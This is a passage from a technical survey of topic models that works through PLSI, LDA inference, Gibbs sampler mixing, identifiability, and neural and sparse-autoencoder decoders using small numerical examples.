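p(θ|w, α, β) ∝ p(θ|α) Π_n Σ_k θ_k β_{k,w_n}.

With α = 1, p(θ|α) is constant, so the θ that maximises the posterior is the maximum-likelihood θ that PLSI computes. The same holds for the topics if they also have a flat Dirichlet prior. PLSI is therefore LDA with uniform priors, fitted by maximum a posteriori estimation, which keeps only the most probable value of each unknown. A PLSI user who accepts this interpretation can keep the fitted topics and score new documents with LDA's integral.

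The remaining difference is that PLSI maximises over θ, while LDA averages over it. This matters most in short documents. Suppose the first word of a document is *goal*. The most probable θ under a uniform prior puts all the weight on sport, which gives *vote* a probability of 0.02 as the next word. LDA also includes the many other values of θ that could have produced *goal*, so its average proportion for sport is 0.65 and it gives *vote* a probability of 0.19. In a document with thousands of words, the two probabilities would be nearly the same.

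Maximisation also fails for the small values of α that suit real text. When α is below 1, the Dirichlet density is infinite at the edges of the simplex. In the four-word example, this makes the posterior density infinite at both ends of the line between the topics, whatever the document contains, so there is no sensible "most probable" θ.

### Variational inference

To use LDA, one needs the posterior of θ and z given the words, whose denominator is the integral p(w|α, β). Multiplying out the product inside the integral gives a separate term for every way of assigning one of K topics to each of the N words, or K^N terms. Each term is easy to integrate, but a 100-word document and 100 topics give 10²⁰⁰ of them, so practical methods approximate the posterior.

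Blei and colleagues use variational inference, which picks a family of simpler distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. Their family is

q(θ, z|γ, φ) = q(θ|γ) Π_n q(z_n|φ_n).

Here q(θ|γ) is a Dirichlet with its own parameters γ for each document, and φ_n is a list of K probabilities for the topic of word n. The simplification is that q treats θ and the topics of the words as independent of each other, which they are not in the true posterior. For any γ and φ,

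log p(w|α, β) = L(γ, φ) + KL(q ‖ p),

where KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the true posterior and L is an expression that a computer can evaluate. The divergence is never negative, so L is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and raising L brings q closer to the posterior. Setting the derivatives of L to zero gives two updates, which the algorithm repeats in turn:

φ_nk ∝ β_{k,w_n} exp( Ψ(γ_k) ),

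γ_k = α_k + Σ_n φ_nk.

The function Ψ is the derivative of log Γ. The update for φ is PLSI's E-step with exp(Ψ(γ_k)) in place of the topic proportion. The update for γ adds up the responsibilities, as PLSI's M-step does, but starts from α_k instead of zero. For large γ_k, exp(Ψ(γ_k)) is about γ_k − 0.5, but at γ_k = 0.1 it is only 0.00003. A topic with almost no words in a document is therefore very unlikely to gain any, which keeps most proportions close to zero when α is small.

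In the ten-word document from the previous section, with α = 0.1, both γ's start at 5.1. After one round they are 6.8 for sport and 3.4 for politics, and they settle at about 8.3 and 1.9. The average proportion of sport under this Dirichlet is 0.81, close to the 0.79 from PLSI.

Learning the topics takes an outer loop. The E-step runs the two updates to convergence in every document, and the M-step sets β_kw in proportion to the total φ that topic k has for word w across the collection. A separate Newton-Raphson step re-estimates α. Blei and colleagues found that a document of N words needs roughly N rounds of these updates, so the computation per document grows with N²K. To avoid poor solutions in which several topics are identical, they started each topic from the words of five documents, scaled down to a total weight of two words and smoothed over the whole vocabulary.

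A word that never occurs in the training data would have probability zero in every topic, so any new document containing it would have probability zero too. A second Dirichlet prior, over the topics' word distributions and with a single parameter η, prevents this by adding η to the count of every word in every topic.

The γ's also serve as a short description of a document. Subtracting α_k from γ_k gives the expected number of words from topic k. In a 100-topic model of Associated Press articles, most of these differences were near zero for the article about the Hearst Foundation's donation, and only four were one word or more. Blei and colleagues tested these descriptions on 8,000 Reuters news items by training a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on either 50 γ's or all 15,818 word counts. The classifier had to recognise items about company earnings in one task and items about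 grain in another. It did as well or better with the γ's at almost every training size, though they wanted more evidence before relying on this result.

Variational inference is popular mainly because it is fast. In *Robust and Scalable Variational Bayes*, Madrid Padilla, Fan and Lin (2025) describe it as turning a sampling problem into an optimisation problem. In their tests, which included LDA, the variational version of their method took less time than the sampling version. A neural network can also learn to output a document's variational parameters directly, without rounds of updates. However, more computation cannot remove the error that comes from treating θ and z as independent.

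### Collapsed Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling approximates the posterior by drawing random samples from it. *Finding scientific topics* (Griffiths and Steyvers, 2004) introduced the version that became standard for LDA and used it to analyse abstracts from the journal PNAS. The method first assigns each token (an occurrence of a word) a random topic. It then goes through the tokens one at a time and redraws each token's topic, given the current topics of all the others.

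This version is "collapsed" because it integrates θ and β out of the model and keeps track only of the assignments z. The integrals of the Dirichlet distributions are ratios of gamma functions of the counts. Changing the topic of one token changes each count by at most one, and since Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x), nearly everything cancels. What remains is

p(z_i = k | other assignments, words) ∝ (n_dk + α) × (n_kw + η) / (n_k + Vη).

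Here n_dk is the number of tokens in document d assigned to topic k, n_kw is the number of tokens of word w assigned to topic k in the whole collection, and n_k is the total number of tokens assigned to topic k. All three counts exclude the token being redrawn. The first factor is larger for topics that are common in the document, and the second is larger for topics in which the word is common.

Suppose the token is *party*, with α = 0.1, η = 0.01 and V = 4. Of the other tokens in the document, 6 have topic A and 3 have topic B. In the whole collection each topic has 100 tokens, and *party* accounts for 10 of those in A and 38 of those in B. The scores are

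A: (6 + 0.1) × (10 + 0.01) / (100 + 0.04) = 0.610,

B: (3 + 0.1) × (38 + 0.01) / (100 + 0.04) = 1.178.

Topic B gets probability 1.178 / (0.610 + 1.178) = 0.66. The EM algorithm would split the token between the topics in proportion to their probabilities. Gibbs sampling instead assigns the whole token to one topic at random, choosing B about two times out of three. If it chooses B, B's counts go up by one before the next draw. Other occurrences of *party* then become slightly more likely to be assigned to B, and this feedback gradually forms the topics.

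After many passes, the counts give estimates of both sets of parameters:

θ_dk = (n_dk + α) / (N_d + Kα),

β_kw = (n_kw + η) / (n_k + Vη).

With *party* in B, for example, the document's proportions would be 6.1/10.2 = 0.60 and 4.1/10.2 = 0.40.

An uncollapsed sampler instead keeps θ and β, and alternates between drawing them and drawing every token's topic. According to *Blocking Collapsed Gibbs Sampler for Latent Dirichlet Allocation Models* (2016), earlier experiments found that collapsing leads to better predictions. But an appendix to *Pólya Urn Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2017) gives a case outside LDA in which a collapsed sampler is arbitrarily slower than an uncollapsed one. The uncollapsed sampler can also process all tokens in parallel, because their topics are independent given θ and β.

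### How long the sampler has to run

If it runs long enough, a Gibbs sampler visits each assignment of topics to tokens in proportion to its posterior probability. The number of updates this takes is the mixing time, and few users know it for their own data. Redrawing one token's topic at a time can be slow when a group of tokens needs to change topic, because changing the first few makes the assignment less probable. *Blocking Collapsed Gibbs Sampler for Latent Dirichlet Allocation Models* therefore proposes redrawing the topics of groups of tokens together.

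Jonasson (2017), in *Slow mixing for Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, argued that the mixing time can grow exponentially with document length, even with only two documents, two topics and two words. Word 1 makes up 30% of one document and 60% of the other. The sampler can give each word its own topic or each document its own topic, and he concludes that it gets stuck near either solution. The proof has a gap, because it considers changes to each of four counts alone but not changes to them together. Any two topics fit both documents exactly if word 1 has a probability of at most 0.3 in one and at least 0.6 in the other. These pairs of topics form a continuous path between the two solutions, and the posterior probability is the same along the whole path to leading order, so this example gives no reason to expect an exponential mixing time.

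Jonasson (2026) gives a much more general analysis in *The mixing time of Mean-Field Gibbs-Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*. He proves that when the topics are known and the sampler only has to assign a topic to each token, the mixing time is proportional to n log n, where n is the total number of tokens. One pass through the collection takes n updates, so the number of passes needed grows only with log n. Assigning topics in new documents with a fitted model is therefore fast.

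When the sampler also has to learn the topics, the time it needs depends on the shape of the posterior. If the posterior has a single peak and meets some regularity conditions, the time is again proportional to n log n. If it has several separate peaks, the time is at least exponential in n, because the sampler has to pass through very improbable assignments to get from one peak to another. Jonasson distinguishes peaks that differ only in how the topics are labelled from peaks that describe different topics. The sampler can safely miss peaks of the first kind, but the second kind is a real problem, and Jonasson thinks it may be typical of LDA with two or more documents. For data that do come from two topics, Jonasson conjectures that there are at most two peaks, and that with a symmetric Dirichlet they differ only in their labels. Numerical searches on small examples support this conjecture.

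One of those examples has two documents and two words. For a collection of 10,000 tokens, the formula gives about 39 passes at a favourable setting of the Dirichlet parameter and about 22,000 near the setting where two peaks merge into one. These numbers don't carry over directly to ordinary use, because the analysis lets α and η grow in proportion to the collection, and the favourable setting corresponds to α = 1,000. With fixed values such as 0.1, and data that fit two topics exactly, Jonasson expects a time of order n², since many topic pairs fit equally well.

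In practice, users run several samplers from different random starts and compare the topics. If the topics differ in more than their order, at least some of the samplers have not mixed.

### Choosing the number of topics

LDA takes the number of topics, K, as given, and Blei and colleagues do not suggest that a collection has a true number. *Finding scientific topics* chooses K by Bayesian model selection, which compares how probable the collection is under each K after averaging over all possible topics and proportions. This averaging accounts for the extra freedom of a larger model, so raising K doesn't automatically make the collection more probable.

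Many applied researchers choose the number of topics by combining perplexity with their own reading of the topics. *5335 days of Implementation Science*, a study of the abstracts in one journal, tried from 2 to 60 topics. Perplexity was still improving at the higher numbers, but too many of the additional topics added no new concept, and the researchers settled on 30. They also fixed the random seed so that others could reproduce the result, but this does not show that another seed would produce similar topics. In *Combining topic models with bipartite blockmodelling*, the authors separately read the topics from models with 5, 10 and 15 topics, decided that the right level of detail lay between 10 and 15, and chose 13 after fitting the values in between.

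Even a well-chosen K leaves some unusable topics. *A Computational Approach to Qualitative Analysis in Large Textual Datasets* fitted 45 topics and judged 33 of them to be about an identifiable subject, such as one with the words *show*, *tv*, *news* and *television*. Readers who see only the labelled topics can't tell how much of the text the other topics account for.

### Priors and stop words

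In the update formulas, α and η act as imaginary tokens added to the real counts. In a 200-word document with 100 topics, α = 1 adds 100 imaginary words, so a third of the estimated topic proportions comes from the prior. With α = 0.1, the prior contributes about 5%. The parameter η has a larger effect because it applies to every word in the vocabulary. For a topic with 10,000 tokens and the 23,075-word vocabulary of the Associated Press corpus, η = 1 would account for 70% of the topic's probability and η = 0.01 for about 2%. Too large an α makes every document look like the same blend of topics, and too large an η flattens the topics so that they start to resemble one another.

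Most users choose symmetric priors by rule of thumb. Wallach, Mimno and McCallum (2009), in *Rethinking LDA*, tested whether the α's should differ across topics and the η's across words. Letting the α's differ brought substantial benefits, probably because some topics are more common than others. Letting the η's differ brought no benefit. Wallach (2009) explains in *topic modeling* that topics should be as distinct as possible, and a prior that favours common words pulls them all towards the word frequencies of the whole collection. Wallach and colleagues also found that unequal α's make the results less sensitive to the choice of K and to very frequent words, and recommended that estimating them from the data become the new standard.

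Very frequent words cause trouble because they occur with everything. Researchers usually delete a list of "stop words" such as *the* and *of* before fitting, and Blei and colleagues removed 50 of them for their perplexity tests. But a general list misses words that are frequent in a particular field, such as *said* in news reports. The 2001 paper prints five topics from its Associated Press sample, and *said* is among the three most probable words in all of them, including those about schools, company profits and AIDS. Such a word doesn't help readers tell the topics apart. Researchers can add it to the stop list or give the topics unequal α's, so that one common topic can absorb it.

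Other faults are easier to miss, such as two unrelated subjects merging into one topic. This seems to have happened to the topic that Blei and colleagues labelled "Education" in the 2003 paper. Its first five words are *school*, *students*, *schools*, *education* and *teachers*, and a reader who stopped there would not notice a problem. But its top fifteen also include *Haiti* and the surnames of two Haitian presidents of the late 1980s, *Manigat* and *Namphy*. Such a merger can come from too few topics or from a poor local maximum. Reading the articles with the highest proportion of the topic would reveal it quickly, because some would be about classrooms and others about Haitian politics.

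## When the data determine the topics

A topic model can fit a collection perfectly and still have the wrong topics, because in some collections several different sets of topics produce exactly the same word distribution for every document. Better starting values or longer runs can fix a poor fit, but they don't help to identify the right set, and neither does more text of the same kind.

### Two sets of topics for one corpus

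The four-word example shows how this happens. Blend its sport topic A and politics topic B slightly, to get A′ = 0.9A + 0.1B and B′ = 0.1A + 0.9B, and change the document's proportions from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.75, 0.25):

| Word | A | B | 0.7A + 0.3B | A′ | B′ | 0.75A′ + 0.25B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.356 | 0.452 | 0.068 | 0.356 |
| match | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.296 | 0.352 | 0.128 | 0.296 |
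| vote | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.164 | 0.068 | 0.452 | 0.164 |
| party | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.184 | 0.128 | 0.352 | 0.184 |

The two mixtures are identical because the new one contains 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 of topic A. In general, a document with a share a of topic A needs a share (a − 0.1)/0.8 of A′. This share is between 0 and 1 when a is between 0.1 and 0.9, so the swap works for a whole corpus if every document is in that range. One document with a = 0.95 would rule out the swap, because the document would need 1.06 of A′ and −0.06 of B′.

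With K topics, write β for the matrix whose rows are the topics. For any invertible matrix T whose rows sum to one,

Θβ = (ΘT⁻¹)(Tβ),

and the new factors are a valid topic model as long as neither contains a negative number. If T only reorders the topics, nothing of substance changes. The model is identifiable when reorderings are the only choices of T that work. PLSI has no built-in condition to guarantee this, and Ke, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Text Analysis*, list it among the weaknesses of fitting the model by EM.

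*Learning Topic Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021) describes fitting K topics as finding a shape with K corners that encloses every document's word distribution. With two topics, the shape is a line segment. Suppose the documents' shares of A run from 0.1 to 0.9. The shortest segment that covers them ends at the two most extreme documents, so its topics are A′ and B′. The longest extends past A and B until some word's probability reaches zero at each end. Its sport topic is (0.52, 0.39, 0, 0.09) and its politics topic is (0, 0.09, 0.52, 0.39). Infinitely many segments lie between these two, and all fit equally well.

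### Anchor words

On the longest segment, only the sport topic can produce *goal* and only the politics topic can produce *vote*. A word with positive probability in exactly one topic is called an anchor word. For news articles about politics, finance and crime, Ke and colleagues suggest *Nasdaq* as an anchor word for finance and *gunshot* for crime. Separability is the assumption that every topic has at least one anchor word. If it holds, and the matrix of topic proportions has rank K, only one set of topics fits.

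An anchor word's frequency tracks its topic's share of the document. If only the sport topic can produce *goal*, then p(goal|d) is the document's sport share times a constant, here 0.52. The example document has p(goal|d) = 0.356 and p(vote|d) = 0.164, which gives shares of 0.68 and 0.32. The constants don't have to be known in advance, because the shares must sum to one in every document. Once the shares are known, linear equations give the probabilities of each topic's other words.

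*Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (Phelan and Campbell, 2025) describes the successive projection algorithm, a simple way to find the anchors. The algorithm treats each word's counts across the documents as a vector. The first anchor is the word farthest from the origin, the second is the word farthest from the line through the first, and the third is the word farthest from the plane through the first two. Once it has K anchors, the algorithm expresses every other word's counts as a non-negative combination of the anchors' counts. It returns the same topics every time because it has no random starting values. Phelan and Campbell applied it to reviews of Canadian beers. They impose anchor words as a constraint and do not claim that the text has them.

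If A and B generated the text, *goal* is not quite an anchor word, because B gives it a probability of 0.02. The method would then return the topics at the ends of the longest segment, which slightly exaggerate the contrast between sport and politics. The error grows when topics share more vocabulary. Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2016) consider the anchor-word assumption reasonable in some cases but doubtful for closely related topics that share many key words (*Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling*).

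### Minimum volume and the sufficiently scattered condition

One can also impose separability on the documents by assuming that each topic has at least one document entirely about that topic. These pure documents are at the corners of the true shape, so no smaller shape can enclose all the documents. This suggests choosing the topics that span the smallest volume, or the shortest segment when there are two topics.

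The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker than the strong requirement of pure documents. With three topics, the possible topic proportions form a triangle, and a rubber band stretched around the documents in it must enclose the circle that touches each side at its midpoint. A further clause excludes borderline cases. Chen and colleagues prove that if the documents satisfy the condition and the topics are linearly independent, the smallest shape is unique and has the true topics at its corners.

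Six documents can be enough. Let their proportions be (0.7, 0.3, 0) and its five reorderings. None of them is more than 70% about one topic, yet the condition holds. With (2/3, 1/3, 0) and its reorderings it fails at the borderline, because the documents then form a regular hexagon, and turning the triangle by 60 degrees gives another triangle of the same area around them. With (0.6, 0.4, 0) a turned triangle with only 64% of the area fits, so choosing the smallest volume gives the wrong topics. (This assumes that the turned topics contain no negative probabilities.)

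So the condition depends more on documents that omit a topic entirely than on pure documents. Each edge of the triangle must contain documents on both sides of its midpoint. In *Minimum Volume Topic Modeling*, Jang and Hero (2019) argue that this is realistic because collections usually include documents that use only some of the topics. With only two topics, though, a document that omits one is entirely about the other, so the condition again requires pure documents.

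With more topics, a ball replaces the circle, and checking whether the documents enclose it is NP-complete. Chen and colleagues suggest testing random points on the ball's surface instead. If any point lies outside the documents' hull, the condition fails. In practice the true proportions are unknown, so the test must use estimates.

Huang and colleagues apply the condition to words. Each word is a point in the triangle, and its position shows how the word divides among the topics. Anchor words are at the corners, but the words only have to surround the circle, so no topic needs an anchor word. Huang and colleagues find the topics by factoring a table of word co-occurrences and minimising the determinant of the topic correlation matrix. According to Chen and colleagues, this leads to the largest shape, not the smallest. The two criteria would therefore give different answers in the four-word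 example. Neither would return A and B, because the example has no anchor words or pure documents.

### What a Dirichlet prior adds

PLSI assigns the same likelihood to A and B as to A′ and B′, but LDA does not. A uniform Dirichlet prior spreads the documents evenly over the segment between the topics. The segment from A′ to B′ is 0.8 times as long as the one from A to B, so the density on it is 1.25 times as high. If the documents are long enough to locate their points precisely, each document is 1.25 times as probable under A′ and B′. For a hundred documents, the ratio is 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about five billion. Chen and colleagues show that, for any number of topics and long documents, maximising LDA's likelihood under a uniform prior amounts to finding the topics that enclose the documents in the smallest volume. Other Dirichlet priors minimise a weighted volume.

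This is the correct behaviour if the documents come from a uniform distribution. The probability that a hundred such documents all have shares of A between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.8¹⁰⁰, about 2 in 10 billion, and a single long document outside that range would be strong evidence against A′ and B′. A Dirichlet distribution has positive density throughout the simplex, so a large enough collection drawn from it has documents close to every corner. When a known Dirichlet generates the proportions, mild conditions, such as linearly independent topics, are therefore enough for identifiability.

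But suppose A and B generated the text and every document mixes them, with shares between 0.1 and 0.9. Then the uniform prior is wrong for these documents, and LDA will return A′ and B′ instead, with confidence that increases with the number of documents. The prior also does not remove poor local optima.

Even when the topics are identifiable, estimating them may require long documents. For d documents of n words each, Chen and colleagues derive an error bound of order √(log max(n, d) / n), which does not improve with more documents. Methods that assume anchor words achieve an error rate of 1/√(nd), which improves with both the number and the length of documents.

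### The freedom of a neural decoder

Write the typical neural decoder as p = softmax(Wh), where h holds K numbers and W has a row of K weights for each word. For any invertible K × K matrix R,

(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh.

Replacing W by WR⁻¹ and h by Rh therefore leaves every prediction the same, wherever the latent vectors lie. If the encoder ends in a linear layer, that layer can absorb R, and the two networks compute the same function of the input.

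If h = (1.5, 0.5) and R maps (h₁, h₂) to (h₁ + h₂, h₂ − h₁), the new latent vector is (2, −1).

| Word | Weights in W | Weights in WR⁻¹ | Score in both | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | 3 | 0.69 |
| match | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| vote | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.09 |
| party | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.06 |

In W, one column corresponds to sport and the other to politics. In WR⁻¹, the first coordinate raises the scores of all four words and the second contrasts politics with sport. Both descriptions are accurate, so without further constraints neither pair of axes is uniquely the model's "topics". Softmax also ignores any constant added to all the scores. Adding the same vector to every row of W therefore changes no predictions, so even the sign of a single weight means little.

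The matrix T plays the same role in a topic model, but its rows must sum to one and both new factors must stay non-negative. In the example corpus, these constraints keep the sport topic's probability of *goal* between 0.45 and 0.52. A neural decoder with K = 100 has 10,000 free entries in R and no such constraints.

Training choices can restrict R. Many variational autoencoders give h a standard normal prior, whose density depends only on the vector's length. By itself, this prior discourages stretching the axes but allows any rotation. Requiring most coordinates of h to be zero is a stronger restriction, since rotating a vector with few non-zero entries usually produces one with many. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on this idea. They rebuild a network's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

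*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which sparsity is enough to determine a dictionary of directions. Suppose that in each of two dictionaries, no two different combinations of at most k directions produce the same activation. If the data cover enough combinations and both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, then the dictionaries are the same up to order and scale. Real SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, so only experiments can show whether the data determine their features.

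### How well repeated runs of LDA agree

In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) compared LDA runs from different random seeds on simulated text, where the true topics are known. They generated 50 corpora for each of five kinds of topic, with 1,000 documents and ten topics per corpus, and fitted LDA to each corpus 50 times.

When they compared complete word distributions, the runs were much closer to each other than to the true topics, for all five kinds. Some of this gap is unavoidable because all 50 runs use the same corpus and share its chance fluctuations, along with any bias from the prior. Similarly, LDA could return A′ and B′ from every seed when A and B generated the text.

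Comparing only the ten most probable words in each topic gave a similar result, except when the topics had no words in common. In that case, the runs matched the true topics at least as well as they matched each other. This is hard to interpret because all the words in such a topic are equally probable, so its true top ten is arbitrary.

Magsarjav and colleagues also fitted models with 13 to 28 topics to real posts from 20 newsgroups. The top words were most repeatable near 20 topics, but the complete distributions were most repeatable at 13. Anyone who claims that topics are stable therefore has to specify whether they mean the top words or the complete distributions.

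### SAE features across random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the same kind of test on SAEs. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back. They counted a feature as shared if both directions matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the language model Pythia 160M, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 were.

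Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features a model "truly" uses.

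Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They chose the training settings that gave the most consistent features, and matched decoder directions in the resulting SAEs for Pythia 160M had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. This does not mean that 80% of features were shared. Similarity also depended on how often a feature was active, averaging 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common.

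TopK SAEs keep a fixed number k of features active, while ReLU SAEs use a penalty to discourage activity. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more stable, but Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent. A larger experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) supports Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of other runs. At similar sparsity on GPT-2, 9.8% of TopK features were unstable, compared with 0.3% of ReLU features. However, the ReLU SAE reconstructed the activations less well. It explained 83% of their variance, and the TopK SAE explained 89%.

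For their main test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable features lay in a subspace that was much the same from run to run. The axes learned within it seem to depend on the seed, which is the rotation problem on a smaller scale. A simulation with 100 known features supports this explanation. The 80 features that pointed in unrelated directions reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 that shared a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but on GPT-2 it levelled off at about 8%.

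An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning stable features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the 500-million-token SAE's, but in one setup on the model Gemma 2 2B only 2% of the features met a strict matching test. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

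The share of features that recur across seeds also depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that on the small model Pythia 70M, 64% of features recurred across all three seeds with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and 3% with k = 256. At k = 256 most features were hardly ever active, but even among the active ones only about 16% recurred. They matched decoder directions only, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the 42% and 30% above.

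### Measuring stability

The same procedure works for topics and for SAE features:

1. Fit the model several times, changing only the random seed, and keep every run. Five runs are a reasonable minimum.
2. Compute the similarity between every topic in one run and every topic in another. For topics, use both the full word distributions and the top ten words. For SAE features, use the cosine similarity of the decoder directions and, for a stricter test, of the encoder directions too.
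3. Pair the topics one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently.
4. Choose a threshold and report the share of topics that pass it in every run, along with the average similarity. For SAEs the usual threshold is 0.7.

The share of features with similarity above 0.7 can mislead by itself. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports the average similarity and a stricter count that uses both directions, which makes its results easier to compare with other work. Agreement between runs can also look better than it is when they share an initialisation. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of the archetypal SAE to this.

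As a control for chance agreement, Lim and colleagues rotated one set of SAE directions at random before matching, and no rotated pairing reached 0.7. They also checked whether matched features were active on the same words and found a median correlation of 0.90 at k = 64. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few features recurred, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

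A threshold loose enough to allow for noise will also miss small ambiguities. A and A′ have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so this procedure would count them as the same topic even though they give the example document different proportions. Comparing the matched topics' proportions in each document would show the difference, provided some runs return A and others A′. To look for errors that all runs share, one can generate artificial documents from the fitted topics and proportions, fit the model to them, and check whether it recovers the same topics.

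## How to read a neural decoder as a topic model

In PLSI and LDA, the latent vector holds topic proportions, and the decoder uses them to average fixed word distributions. Neural decoders often keep some of these properties and lose others, and a list of top words doesn't reveal which. Five questions help to find out:

1. Is the latent vector on the simplex? If not, its entries aren't shares of anything.
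2. Does each coordinate have one word distribution, the same for every document? If not, there is nothing to print as a topic.
3. Does the decoder average probabilities, or does it add up scores and apply softmax afterwards?
4. Does the latent vector have a prior? The prior affects how many topics a typical document uses, and PLSI cannot score new documents without one.
5. Does an encoder compute the latent vector, or does each document have parameters of its own?

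The table applies these questions to seven models. AVITM fits LDA with a neural encoder, and ProdLDA keeps the encoder but changes the decoder. The embedded topic model computes its topics from word vectors. The last two rows are output stages of language models. One averages several softmax distributions, and the other applies softmax once, which is the usual choice.

| Model | Latent on the simplex? | One fixed word distribution per coordinate? | What the decoder combines | Prior | Source of the latent vector |
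|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLSI | yes | yes | probabilities | none | free parameters for each document |
| LDA | yes | yes | probabilities | Dirichlet | separate inference for each document |
| LDA with AVITM | yes | yes | probabilities | approximate Dirichlet | encoder |
| ProdLDA | yes | yes, after softmax | scores | approximate Dirichlet | encoder |
| Embedded topic model | yes | yes, computed from vectors | probabilities | logistic-normal | encoder |
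| Mixture of softmaxes | yes (the mixture weights) | no, they change with the context | probabilities | none | the network |
| Language model's output layer | no | no | scores | none | the network |

In the language models, the text before the next word takes the place of the document. The latent vector therefore changes at every position, whereas a topic model has one θ for the whole document.

### Averaging probabilities or adding scores

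LDA's decoder averages probabilities, p(w|θ) = Σ_k θ_k β_kw. A product-of-experts decoder gives each topic a score for every word, averages the scores, and applies softmax to the result. If the scores are the logarithms of the β_kw, the weighted sum in the exponent becomes a product of powers:

p(w|θ) = Π_k β_kw^θ_k / Σ_v Π_k β_kv^θ_k.

In *Topic Modeling in New Physics Detection*, Alves, Almeida and Pimentel (2026) write the two decoders side by side in this way, then use both to sort simulated particle collisions. The scores don't have to start as log probabilities. Adding a constant to all of one topic's scores doesn't change the softmax output, so each topic can be normalised without affecting the predictions. The normalised topic is the word distribution of a document entirely about that topic.

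An averaging decoder and a product decoder can therefore have the same topics and agree on every pure document. They differ on the mixed ones. With the sport topic A, the politics topic B and θ = (0.7, 0.3), the four-word example gives:

| Word | Topic A | Topic B | Average | A^0.7 × B^0.3 | Product, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.356 | 0.190 | 0.294 |
| match | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.296 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
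| vote | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.164 | 0.053 | 0.081 |
| party | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.184 | 0.149 | 0.231 |

The most likely word is *goal* under the average and *match* under the product. In topic A, *goal* is 1.32 times as likely as *match*, while in topic B, *match* is 5 times as likely as *goal*. The product raises these ratios to the powers 0.7 and 0.3, which leaves 1.21 in favour of *goal* and 1.62 in favour of *match*. In the average, topic B's larger ratio has little effect because B adds only 0.006 to the probability of *goal* and 0.03 to that of *match*.

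A mixture averages its topics, so it can't give a word a higher probability than the highest any topic gives it. A product can, and in this sense it can be sharper than its parts. For example, it gives *match* a probability of 0.394, although neither topic goes above 0.38. The effect is larger when two topics give one word the same probability but differ on the rest. Suppose one topic gives 0.40 to *bank*, 0.59 to *river* and 0.01 to *loan*, and another gives 0.40 to *bank*, 0.01 to *river* and 0.59 to *loan*. With equal weights, the average leaves *bank* at 0.40 and the product raises it to 0.72.

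With a product, one topic can also make a word unlikely even when its probability under another topic is high. If topic B gave *goal* a probability of one in a million instead of 0.02, the average would still be about 0.35, because topic A supplies nearly all of it, but the product would fall to 0.02. A probability of exactly zero would rule the word out completely, though a topic with finite scores never assigns exactly zero.

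This changes what θ means. In LDA, a proportion of 0.7 for topic A means that A produces about seven words in ten, and Bayes' rule gives A's responsibility for each word, which is the probability that A produced it. A product decoder doesn't draw a topic for each word, so there are no responsibilities to compute. Instead, the log of the ratio between two words' probabilities can be divided among the topics, as in the comparison of *goal* and *match* above. A θ of 0.7 for sport in a product decoder therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the document is about sport. That interpretation comes from LDA.

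### AVITM and ProdLDA

Until the mid-2010s, anyone who changed a topic model usually had to derive a new set of variational updates or a new Gibbs sampler for it. Srivastava and Sutton (2017), in *Autoencoding Variational Inference for Topic Models*, wanted to avoid this work. Their method, AVITM, trains LDA as a variational autoencoder:

1. The encoder takes a document's word counts and outputs K means μ_k and K standard deviations σ_k.
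2. The method draws K standard normal numbers ε_k and sets θ = softmax(μ + σε).
3. The decoder averages the topics with weights θ and computes the log-probability of the document's words.
4. Gradient steps adjust the encoder and the topics together, to raise this log-probability minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior.

The quantity in step 4 is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, like L in Blei and colleagues' variational inference, but one encoder network replaces the separate parameters γ and φ for each document. AVITM also sums exactly over the topic of every word, so it doesn't need to treat θ and those topics as independent. However, it relies on the encoder being accurate. The encoder seems to have been accurate enough here, since further optimisation on the test documents, with the 50 topics held fixed, lowered perplexity only from 1172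 to 1162.

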